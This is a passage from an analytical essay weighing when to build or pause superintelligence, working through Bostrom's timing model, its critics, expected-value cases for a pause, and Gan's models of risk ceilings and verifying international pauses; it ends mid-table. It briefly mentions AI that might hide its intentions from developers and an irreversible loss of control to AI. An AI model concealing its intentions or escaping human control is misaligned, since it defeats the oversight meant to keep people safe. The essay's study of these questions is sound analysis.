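### Where the options come from

Decision theorists usually start with a finished table of options and outcomes and ask which option to choose. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that planners' methods are valuable largely because they help people build the table. Some theories assume that every possible pattern of results across the states is available, which makes the list of options look automatic. In practice, somebody has to think of a policy before anyone can choose it. According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), there is still little philosophical work on how people generate their options.

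Planners often begin with one policy and look for ways it could go wrong. Helgeson's example is Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, where the basic policy might be to adjust the use of the existing runways and start building another. The new runway will certainly make more noise, so the plan adds insulation or compensation for residents. The airport's main airline might move its hub to Paris, so the plan also includes efforts to attract other airlines. If aircraft emissions rise by more than 10%, the airport charges polluting planes higher landing fees. The resulting plan is an option that was not on the managers' original list.

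When there are too many possible policies to write down, a computer can search for good ones. In a study of four connected reservoirs in Vietnam, researchers described each way of operating them with 176 numbers. They looked for policies that no other policy beat on all three goals: electricity, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi. Small changes in how they set up the search could produce a substantially different list of policies.

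The policy that planners start with also affects which *states* they put in the table. Analysts assessing Boston's existing reservoirs divided future climates by whether the system would meet demand at least 95% of the time. That division may be poor for judging a different system. In the AI debate, someone who starts from "build now" will naturally divide the world by whether AI is controllable, whereas someone who starts from a pause will divide it by whether rivals comply. Each table shows one policy's weaknesses in detail and may hide the other's. Helgeson suggests that planners can reduce this bias by repeating the process with several different starting policies.

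Repeating the process can also change earlier results when planners judge policies by regret. One study used regret to compare 24 strategies for California's water supply, and adding a twenty-fifth could have turned some of the main strategy's successes into failures.

### The cost of looking for more options

Someone can always object that there may be a better option nobody has thought of. This objection applies equally to racing, pausing and doing nothing, so it cannot favour one of them. Searching for more options also takes time, during which companies go on building AI unless somebody stops them. Helgeson cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who describes two ways to deal with an unfinished list of options. Decision-makers can choose from the options already on it, or they can postpone the decision and keep looking, perhaps with a temporary measure in the meantime.

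Postponing the decision is itself an option, and whether it is worthwhile can depend on p(doom). Suppose nobody has yet thought of the tests in the first table, and that searching would subtract one point from the outcome and have a 50% chance of finding them. If someone puts the probability of state B at 10%, the tests would be 1.7 points better than the best known option, so the search has an expected benefit of 0.85 points, less than the point it loses. At 25%, the tests would be 3.5 points better and the expected benefit would be 1.75 points, so the search would be worthwhile. These figures assume that the searchers know what they might find and how likely they are to find it. Usually they have to guess both, and they must decide when to stop looking without knowing what they have missed.

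## The argument that earlier superintelligence is better even at high risk

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a reason to want superintelligence soon, even if it might kill everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works this argument out in detail, counting only people who already exist, and often favours speed. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

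Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI companies sometimes make. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette can expect to go on living, whereas everyone alive today will die before long unless medicine improves enormously. The patient may be right to accept a high risk of dying in surgery, but may also be right to wait for a better surgeon.

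### Where the 97% figure comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. A 20-year-old there has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and people whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

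Let *x* be the probability of failure, which is p(doom) conditional on launching now. Launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years on average, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

Almost every published p(doom) is below 97%, so on these assumptions, even people who disagree greatly about the danger should agree that launching now is better than never launching. However, most of those estimates are not conditional on an immediate launch.

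### When a year's wait is worthwhile

People could also launch superintelligence later, when it might be safer. In Bostrom's model, everyone has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5% of its current level.

Suppose the risk is 20%, so the chance of success is 80%. Waiting a year roughly breaks even if safety research lowers the risk to 18%, because that raises the chance of success by a fortieth, to 82%. Launching now gives 80% × 1,400, or 1,120 years. Waiting gives 97.5% × 82% × 1,400, or about 1,119 years, plus the year people live through while waiting.

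The same calculation gives very different answers at other levels of risk:

| Risk if we launch now | Risk in a year's time must be below | Share of the risk that research must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | – |
| 5% | 2.7% | 47% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 79.6% | 0.5% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, delaying the launch for a year of research would lose more life than it saved, even if the research made the launch perfectly safe. If the risk is 80%, the research has to remove only about 1/200 of that risk to justify the delay. A high risk therefore makes waiting much easier to justify, even though the argument is famous for tolerating high risks.

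The answer also depends on age. Someone with ten years left has about a 10% chance of dying within a year, and should wait that year only if doing so cuts the risk from 20% to below about 12%. For a child with 80 years left, a drop to 19% is enough. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner than one that weights everyone equally.

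### The best delay at each level of risk

Bostrom next assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates which delay gives people the longest lives on average. "Now" means that any delay would shorten the average life.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
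| 1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Now | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years | 16 years |
| 50% | Now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | Now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year figure corrects a mistake in Bostrom's table, which lists 14.3 years. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model and got 31.4, which agrees with the paper's formula.

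The longest waits are in the rows where research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, people soon have a safe system. If it achieves nothing, waiting doesn't help, so they should either launch immediately or never launch, depending on the risk.

The rule in each row of the table is to launch once the risk falls to a certain level. That level is about 69% if research removes 1% of the risk each year, 19% if it removes 10%, and 3% if it removes 50%. Two people who expect research to remove 10% a year can therefore agree to launch when the risk reaches 19%, even if one thinks it is now 20% and the other thinks it is 95%. Their expected launch dates would still differ by about 15 years.

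People who estimate the risk differently might disagree about a particular delay. Suppose a government proposes to wait 9.4 years and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the starting risk is 50%, the delay raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If the starting risk is 5%, it lowers life expectancy from 1,330 years to about 1,095. The delay breaks even at a starting risk of about 29%, which is within the range of informed estimates.

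One commenter worried that the best delay under the model would be just as long each year, so the launch would never come. This doesn't happen if research goes as expected, because after a year the risk is lower and the best remaining delay is a year shorter.

### Discounting and risk aversion

The basic model gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. If a person cares 3% less about each successive year, the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18 years today, and the 1,400 years with it only about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97% to 44%.

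Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, which raises the limit to 72%. The next version also allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that each extra year is worth less to them than the one before. When Bostrom estimates the rate of this decline from health economics studies, the limit falls to 61%.

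These adjustments barely change the best delay if safety research is fast, but change it greatly if the research is slow. All the delays below assume an initial risk of 50%.

| Version of the model | 1% of risk removed each year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after success also twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
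| Risk aversion also included | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

In all of these versions, if research removes at least 10% of the risk each year, launching within 18 years is better than never launching, even if the starting risk is 99%. At a starting risk of 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately or within about two months. Between those extremes, whether to launch now or wait depends on the starting risk, the speed of research and the person's values. If research removes none of the risk, the best choice in the fullest version is to launch immediately at a risk of 50% and never to launch at 80%.

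Bostrom's model assumes fairly mild risk aversion. The value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. Without discounting or any improvement in quality of life, this would lower the original 97% limit only to 93%. If the power were 0.1, the limit would be 30%. People who valued their remaining years on a logarithmic scale would accept no risk of immediate death, however long the life they might gain, but they would also have to refuse everyday risks such as crossing a road.

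*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a much more cautious conclusion. It considers a planner who weighs, on humanity's behalf, faster economic growth against the risk that a misaligned AI causes extinction. With a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the AI at all.

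Fast growth doesn't change this because the benefits of wealth have a ceiling. Suppose a year of life is worth 6 units at today's income and no more than 7 at any income. A gamble on unlimited growth with risk *x* is then worth at most 7 × (1 − *x*), so nobody should accept a risk above one in seven, or about 14%. If the ceiling is 6.5, the limit is about 8%. The paper finds that its conclusion can be overturned only if the benefits of wealth have no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

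Much of the difference from Bostrom's result comes from the assumed benefits of success. People who are already comfortable gain little from being a thousand times richer, but they may gain a great deal from living 35 times as long. Bostrom notes that in a similar model by the economist Charles Jones, people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Two people with the same p(doom) could therefore disagree about launching because one expects mainly wealth and the other expects a cure for ageing.

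### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

In the models so far, developers can launch at any time and research always proceeds at the same rate. Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Researchers should learn faster during the pause, because they can study the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that.

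Suppose AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. At a starting risk of 1%, it is best not to pause at all. The best pause is about nine months at 20%, 1.3 years at 50% and 5.7 years at 99%. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause is exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed rate of progress drops. The recommendation of a short pause therefore depends heavily on the guess that research will be very productive for a few months and much less so afterwards.

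If people can also make AGI arrive sooner, in the model it is often better to do so, because the productive period then starts earlier. When AGI would otherwise be 20 years away, the best launch date is earlier than the default at every starting risk Bostrom tests, by 20 years at 1% and by more than nine years at 99%. This is the closest the paper comes to an argument for acceleration that holds at every p(doom). The result holds partly because about 39% of the people alive today would die during a 20-year wait. When AGI is five years away, an earlier launch is better at starting risks up to 50%, but a later one is better at 80% and above.

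Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires developers who hurried to build AGI to stop once they have it, when releasing it would be most profitable. The model also leaves out any extra danger that hurrying might create, such as a race in which rivals neglect safety precautions.

There would be much less urgency if death rates were lower. In one scenario where AGI already exists and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a 3% annual discount rate, or about 15 years at 1.5%.

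Bostrom also adds safety tests. Developers don't know which of seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, is the true one, and they consider all seven equally likely. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk, for example, fails 30% of the time. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk. The developers are better off in both, but the gain is less than 4% because the tests are infrequent and not very accurate.

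### What success brings, and for whom

The 97% limit depends on several assumptions unrelated to how dangerous AI is. The table shows the limit after changing one assumption at a time. The 33% is Bostrom's own figure, and the other changes use made-up numbers in the same formula.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case | 97% |
| Success gives people only 20 extra years | 33% |
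| There is a 20% chance that medicine will give people 1,400 years without superintelligence | 78% |
| Failure is as bad as 1,400 good years are good | 49% |
| The survival of future generations is worth 1,400 years of life to each person alive | 49% |
| It is worth 14,000 years to each person alive | 9% |

Several commenters objected that Bostrom says little about how likely other routes to a long life are. Bostrom calculates what would happen if medicine greatly reduced mortality without superintelligence, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that better medical AI alone would not be enough to reverse ageing, because medical advances often depend on progress in many other industries. He thinks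 the general-purpose systems that would help most are risky for the same reason they are useful. If he is right, people can't get most of the medical benefit while avoiding most of the danger.

Another commenter asked who would receive the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the acceptable risk would fall to roughly one in 80,000. Even with much wider access, an average can hide a serious conflict. If a tenth of humanity gets 1,400 years and everyone else gets the usual 40, the average is 176 years and the acceptable risk is still 77%. But the excluded nine-tenths gain no extra life from launching, so for them no risk is worth taking.

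The model also treats a catastrophe as no worse than instant death. A commenter argued that a few powerful people might use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs to estimate its probability as well as the probability of extinction.

### If starting risk and safety progress are related

Bostrom's tables combine every starting risk with every rate of research. Long delays appear in only a few cells, and Bostrom attributes them to an unusual combination of very high risk and fairly slow progress. But the number of cells doesn't measure how likely that combination is, since difficult alignment could cause both the high risk and the slow progress.

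Suppose the starting risk is equally likely to be 5% or 80%, and research is equally likely to remove 1% or 50% of the risk each year. If high risk coincides with slow research, the best delay is seven months in the safer world and 14 years in the more dangerous one. If high risk coincides with fast research, the best delay is zero in the safer world and 4.6 years in the more dangerous one.

Suppose people have to choose one date without knowing which world they are in. The best delay is a little under ten months if high risk goes with slow research and about 3.6 years if high risk goes with fast research, although the average starting risk is 42.5% in both cases. Difficult alignment therefore shortens the best fixed delay here, because waiting would achieve little in the world where the danger is greatest. It also makes information much more valuable, since someone who learned they were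 in the dangerous world would wait 14 years instead of ten months.

### Whether only existing people count

The most criticized assumption is the person-affecting one, that only people alive today count. Bostrom chose this view to see what follows from it, and told readers that it is not necessarily the one they should adopt "all-things-considered". He compares it to one party in a parliament of moral views.

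Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, replied that the choice of moral view largely settles the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on very small chances of immortality. Habryka also objected that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the condition, as when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy. Bostrom answered that the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", makes the condition clear, and that governments in practice give little weight to people in the distant future.

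Existing people may care about what happens after their deaths. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that many want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, because old people want more time for their grandchildren and young people want faster cures for their grandparents. His argument doesn't cover concern for people not yet born.

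Even moderate concern for them makes a large difference. The commenter who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years.

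Defenders of the person-affecting view replied that people show little concern for distant generations in how they save, vote or decide whether to have children. One argued that if every possible future person counts, the interests of everyone alive today become negligible. This commenter acknowledged that their case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, and so didn't claim that acceleration is right at every p(doom).

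The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse an operation. He thinks such a launch should require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. This objection doesn't depend much on the probability of catastrophe, since even a small risk needs consent. The people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either, although many people think that imposing a new danger needs more justification than failing to remove an old one.

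Bostrom says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and an attempt to improve the timing could make it worse. Häggström suspects that readers will remember the bold claim that high risks are worth taking, while Bostrom can retreat to the modest claim that this follows from certain assumptions. The worry about how people will use the paper is fair, but it doesn't show that any of the calculations are wrong. Someone who quotes the 97% as a reason to launch now ignores the rest of the paper, in which launching now is often worse than waiting.

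### Whether faster growth shortens a dangerous period

A separate argument for acceleration doesn't require a person-affecting view. As Bostrom summarises it, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in a 2020 paper that humanity is now advanced enough to build extremely dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and so raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increased short-term risk. Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

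Suppose the dangerous period would last 50 years, with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 22%. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts only 25 years, the total falls to about 12%, as long as the yearly risk stays the same. If the yearly risk also doubles, the total is again about 22%, so faster growth doesn't reduce it.

Doubling the speed therefore helps if it less than doubles the yearly risk, whether that risk starts at 0.1% or 2%. To that extent, the argument is independent of p(doom). But it works only if the danger comes from spending time at a given level of technology, as it might with nuclear weapons, which someone could fire in any year. If the danger comes from the step to a new technology, such as launching the first superintelligence, taking that step sooner doesn't make it safer. The argument also assumes that the dangerous period will end,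 which is the time-of-perils hypothesis that Thorstad doubts.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a related problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. Suppose all progress jumps ahead by one year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, people get one less year at today's standard of living and one more at the final, presumably higher, standard. But if humanity will end when it invents a fatal technology, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year. Whether general progress is good in the long run therefore depends on what eventually ends humanity, which nobody knows. Ord suggests paying more attention to which kinds of progress come first.

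### Whether safety work makes later failures worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that some safety work could do more harm than good. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Better equipment lets the climber climb higher before falling, so the fall is worse. Similarly, if AI systems are bound to fail at some point, and more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, safety measures that delay the failure will make it more destructive.

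The conclusion follows if failure is inevitable and the benefits before the failure don't make up for the extra damage. But suppose an early failure would certainly do 10 units of damage, while safety work replaces it with some chance of a later failure that does 100. Safety work is then better only if the chance of the later failure is below 10%. Assuming that failure is inevitable means assuming a probability of 100%, so the argument can't persuade someone who thinks safety work has a good chance of preventing the failure altogether.

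## The argument that a pause is better even at low risk

Supporters of a pause often argue that if people delay advanced AI and then learn that it was safe, they can still build it, whereas nobody can try again if they build it and it kills everyone. Waiting therefore seems sensible even to someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, especially if the extra time brings better evidence about the danger.

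A pause isn't dominant, because if AI is safe, people lose by waiting, and some die before its benefits arrive. But the break-even probability of catastrophe could be very low, since extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent.

The argument assumes that a pause is reversible, meaning that people can end it and will then be in at least as good a position to build AI safely as they were before.

### An expected-value calculation

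One supporter of a pause offers a calculation to anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more. It compares building superintelligence by 2034 with delaying it until 2100. The supporter generously gives the early date a 50% chance of going well, and the later date 70% because safety researchers would have more time. The supporter values a good outcome at the output of a trillion Earths, and assumes the 66-year delay loses 1% of that. A bad outcome loses a trillion future lives at a million dollars each, a tiny total by comparison. A future without superintelligence counts as zero.

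If a good outcome in 2034 is worth 100, the expected value of building early is 50% × 100, or 50, and that of waiting is 70% × 99, or 69.3.

The supporter invites readers to try their own numbers and doubts that any reasonable choice would reverse the result. But the example uses a risk of 50%, and the result is much less secure at 5%. A pause can't add 20 points to a 95% chance of success. If a pause instead cuts the risk by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, building early is worth 95 and waiting is worth 96% × 99, or 95.04, which is almost the same.

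The table shows how far each input could rise, with the others fixed, before building early became better.

| Input | Value in the calculation | Limit if a pause cuts risk from 50% to 30% | Limit if it cuts risk from 5% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a good future's value that the delay loses | 1% | 28.6% | 1.04% |
| Chance that, after a pause, humanity never builds superintelligence | 0% | 27.8% | 0.04% |
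| Value of a future that misaligned AI controls, if a good one is worth 100 | About 0 | 96.5 | 4 |

The third row matters to people who think an AI that replaced us might create something valuable. Someone who fears it would create vast suffering should enter a negative number, which strengthens the case for a pause.

The 1% in the first row is a high estimate of the loss from delay if humanity's future could last a billion years. If that loss is negligible, the 0.04% in the second row rises to about 1%. But for someone who counts only existing people, 1% is far too low an estimate of the loss, because in Bostrom's basic model only about a fifth of them would live to see the later date.

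At a 5% risk, then, even someone who cares about the far future needs to be nearly sure that a pause would end.

### The best version of a pause

*AI pause can be the best course of action*, a 2024 forum post, says that people argue too much about how high the risk is and too little about whether a pause would lower it. Its author puts the risk at 70% but thinks a pause could be right even at 5%. The author would consider a five-year delay clearly worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 5% to 4%, despite the preventable deaths in those years. Someone who gave weight only to existing people could disagree, because the same delay would shorten average life expectancy in Bostrom's model from 1,330 years to about 1,190.

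The author also wants critics to judge a pause by the best version its supporters could realistically get. This is fair, because the faults of a badly designed ban are no reason to reject a treaty that avoids them. But a campaign for the best version could produce a worse one, and the case for campaigning has to account for that risk, as with Plan A.

A commenter on the post worried that campaigning too early would discredit the idea of a pause. In the commenter's scenario, a huge campaign to stop OpenAI's GPT-5, which had not yet come out, fails and nothing terrible happens. The same thing happens with the next two models, and by the time a dangerous system arrives, people no longer take the idea of a pause seriously. The commenter would therefore wait for signs of imminent danger, even with a p(doom) of 5%. The author agreed that timing was important.

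### Pauses that don't end

Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty banning them in 1963. But the United States lifted a 2014 moratorium on some gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

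In 2023, one opponent of a long AI pause put the chance at 10–50% that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed end date. Developers may never be able to prove that an AI is safe, because it might be hiding its intentions. If governments demand proof before they end a pause, the pause could continue by default. Governments may also fear a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ends, and the longer they wait, the bigger that jump could be.

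Bostrom describes two other ways to postpone a launch forever. A government could decide "not today" each time the launch date arrived, much as people who have decided to swim often hesitate at the edge of cold water. Or the people in charge might be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few decades, by which time other healthy, middle-aged people would have replaced them.

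A long pause would also get harder to enforce as training AI became cheaper. If a ban on making advanced chips raised the price of computing power tenfold, but the price would otherwise halve every two to three years, it would return to its original level within about seven to ten years. Researchers also keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, and governments might have to monitor their work and suppress publications to stop them. The 2023 critic concluded that a pause lasting many decades would probably need a global police state.

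Supporters of a pause replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted such a state. That seems plausible, but it replaces the worry that a pause would never end with the worry that it would end too soon. Supporters also said that a pause could do most of its good without being indefinite, and that it need not cover every kind of AI. Governments could permit particular kinds as experts found them safe, just as countries can use nuclear power without testing bombs. One reader thought that decades of delay would be worthwhile even for a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe.

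The critic accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the evidence of danger was too weak to justify a police state. This objection to a pause therefore also depends on p(doom).

A long ban is still easier to reverse than extinction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that governments have a 2% chance of lifting the ban each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity has about a 5% chance of dying out before the ban ends. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, the chance is about 0.5%. Someone who thinks AI would have removed those other dangers should support the ban only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance of dying out during the ban. A ban that cut the risk from AI from 5% to 4% would meet that condition if the yearly risk from other dangers were 0.01%, but not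 if it were 0.1%.

### Other ways a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm apart from delaying AI's benefits, including a permanent ban and a totalitarian system of enforcement. Others would leave the world in a worse position when development resumed. Research could move underground or to less cooperative countries. If the pause exempted national security work, armed forces might take over development, with less public oversight and perhaps less skill at making AI safe. And if chips and training methods kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards, before anyone had learned to live with weaker systems.

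A campaign for a pause can do harm even if it fails. It might show rival governments how important AI is and so intensify a race. AI companies might unite to defend themselves and push safety researchers aside, and some campaigners might become violent. But a failed campaign could also do good, for example if governments funded more safety research as a compromise.

Bostrom considers these harms "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are or how much they would raise the risk of catastrophe. A supporter of a pause could accept the whole list and still think the benefits are larger.

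The dangers also depend on who pauses. A leading company could use its lead for extra safety work without any new law, and its pause would end when a rival caught up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but today's leads are only a few months long. A government could impose a longer pause, but it would be more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if it came from a mass movement against AI. A strictly enforced global ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because no country could continue development. A more limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. For instance, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. This may be close to the best realistic version that supporters of a pause have in mind.

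### How likely a pause must be to hold

Suppose that an attempted pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it holds and raises it by 5 if it fails, perhaps because secret projects take over. If *h* is the chance that it holds, the expected change in risk, in percentage points, is

5 × (1 − *h*) − 10 × *h* = 5 − 15*h*

The attempt lowers the expected risk only if *h* is above one third. This threshold is the same for every starting risk from 10% to 95%, the range in which both changes are possible. If the attempt also has downsides as bad as two points of extra risk, the expression becomes 7 − 15*h*, and the threshold rises to about 47%.

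The argument therefore doesn't depend on p(doom), but it does depend on *h*, which people also dispute. Two people with p(doom)s of 15% and 80%, conditional on no attempt, should make the same choice if they agree about *h*. But two people who both put p(doom) at 50% should choose differently if one expects the pause to hold 60% of the time and the other expects 30%.

As with restraint in a race, the starting risk matters again if the effects of a pause are proportional to it. Suppose a pause cuts the risk by a fifth if it holds and raises it by a tenth if it fails, while its other downsides still count for two points.

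| Risk without an attempted pause | Chance of holding that the attempt needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 80% | 42% |

The fixed cost is why someone who starts at 10% needs to be certain that the pause will hold. Without it, the threshold would be one third in every row.

### Danger ahead and danger while waiting

The examples so far assume that a successful pause lowers the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when it would. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that is better than top human experts at almost every mental task. Gan takes most of the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the model, a company at full speed gets through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of an irreversible loss of control.

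As in the argument about faster growth, danger comes both from time spent at one level of technology and from each advance. A pause stops the advances, but the current model keeps running. Meanwhile, safety research continues and makes every later model less dangerous. For a short pause, if development afterwards follows the same path it would have taken anyway, the danger that each month of waiting removes is

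*m* × *A* − *w*

Here *A* is the danger still ahead, *w* is the danger from pausing for a month, and *m* is the monthly rate at which safety research reduces later danger. Gan adds up danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is 0.002, so a month of waiting removes about 0.117 of hazard. Later, the current model is more dangerous and less danger remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9, waiting adds more danger than it removes. That point moves to month 16.7 if the company puts its freed computing power into safety research, or to month 14.8 if it uses that power to serve customers.

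Halving every hazard would halve both *A* and *w*, so the result would keep the same sign. In this model, whether a short pause lowers the risk therefore depends on whether *m* is greater than *w* / *A*, not on the level of p(doom). That ratio is only about 0.0017 at the start. Gan's *m* is 50 times that, but nobody has measured *m*. Gan chose the value to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that capping companies' risk, with outside assessors to check it, would lower the 75% to about 40%.

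On these assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. A later pause can be better if working with stronger models makes safety research more productive. If that productivity triples over the period and half of any early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best pause starts in month 9.2 and lowers the risk to 27%.

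If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by about five points, because the company's computing power grows while it waits and it then passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk by about eight points. The first result runs against the worry that a pause would lead to explosive progress, but it depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of each advance is the same however fast the company makes it.

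Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on monthly danger and a delay of no more than 12 months, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. No policy can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is at least 69% as productive, one policy can guarantee both by having the company use all its computing power for safety for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow that path with an eighth of the total instead of half and use the rest for safety. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months.

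The 57% and 69% thresholds stay the same when Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, 10% or 5%. But Gan also lowers the limit on monthly danger, from about 4.8% to 0.18%, so the regulator makes a much stricter promise in the 5% case.

A monthly limit can also backfire when safety research is weak. If the research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, Gan's way of enforcing the limit raises the total risk from 75% to 95%, because it slows the company so much that a small monthly danger adds up over a very long time.

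### How long countries could verify a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country six months behind the leader. The rival initially makes about four-fifths of its progress by picking up the leader's advances, but it picks them up more slowly as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up.

If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. But a permanent limit on monthly danger in the leading country raises the global risk to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in the period, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the less careful rival catch up.

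These figures assume that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. On that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until its own development is complete, the risk after the same pause is 79%, compared with 99% for a race.

Two countries can sustain a pause for longer together than one can alone, but each may be tempted to cheat. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up, and inspectors have less time to discover it. This happens even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

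In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 units if both keep the agreement, and a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the race resumes and each country gets 1. Cheating gains a country nothing if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%, because 32% × 1 + 68% × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time available to discover cheating shrinks, countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance that high. They will pay at most the 1.5 units they gain by avoiding a race, which is enough for about 0.056 expected discoveries a month.

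| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Expected discoveries a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
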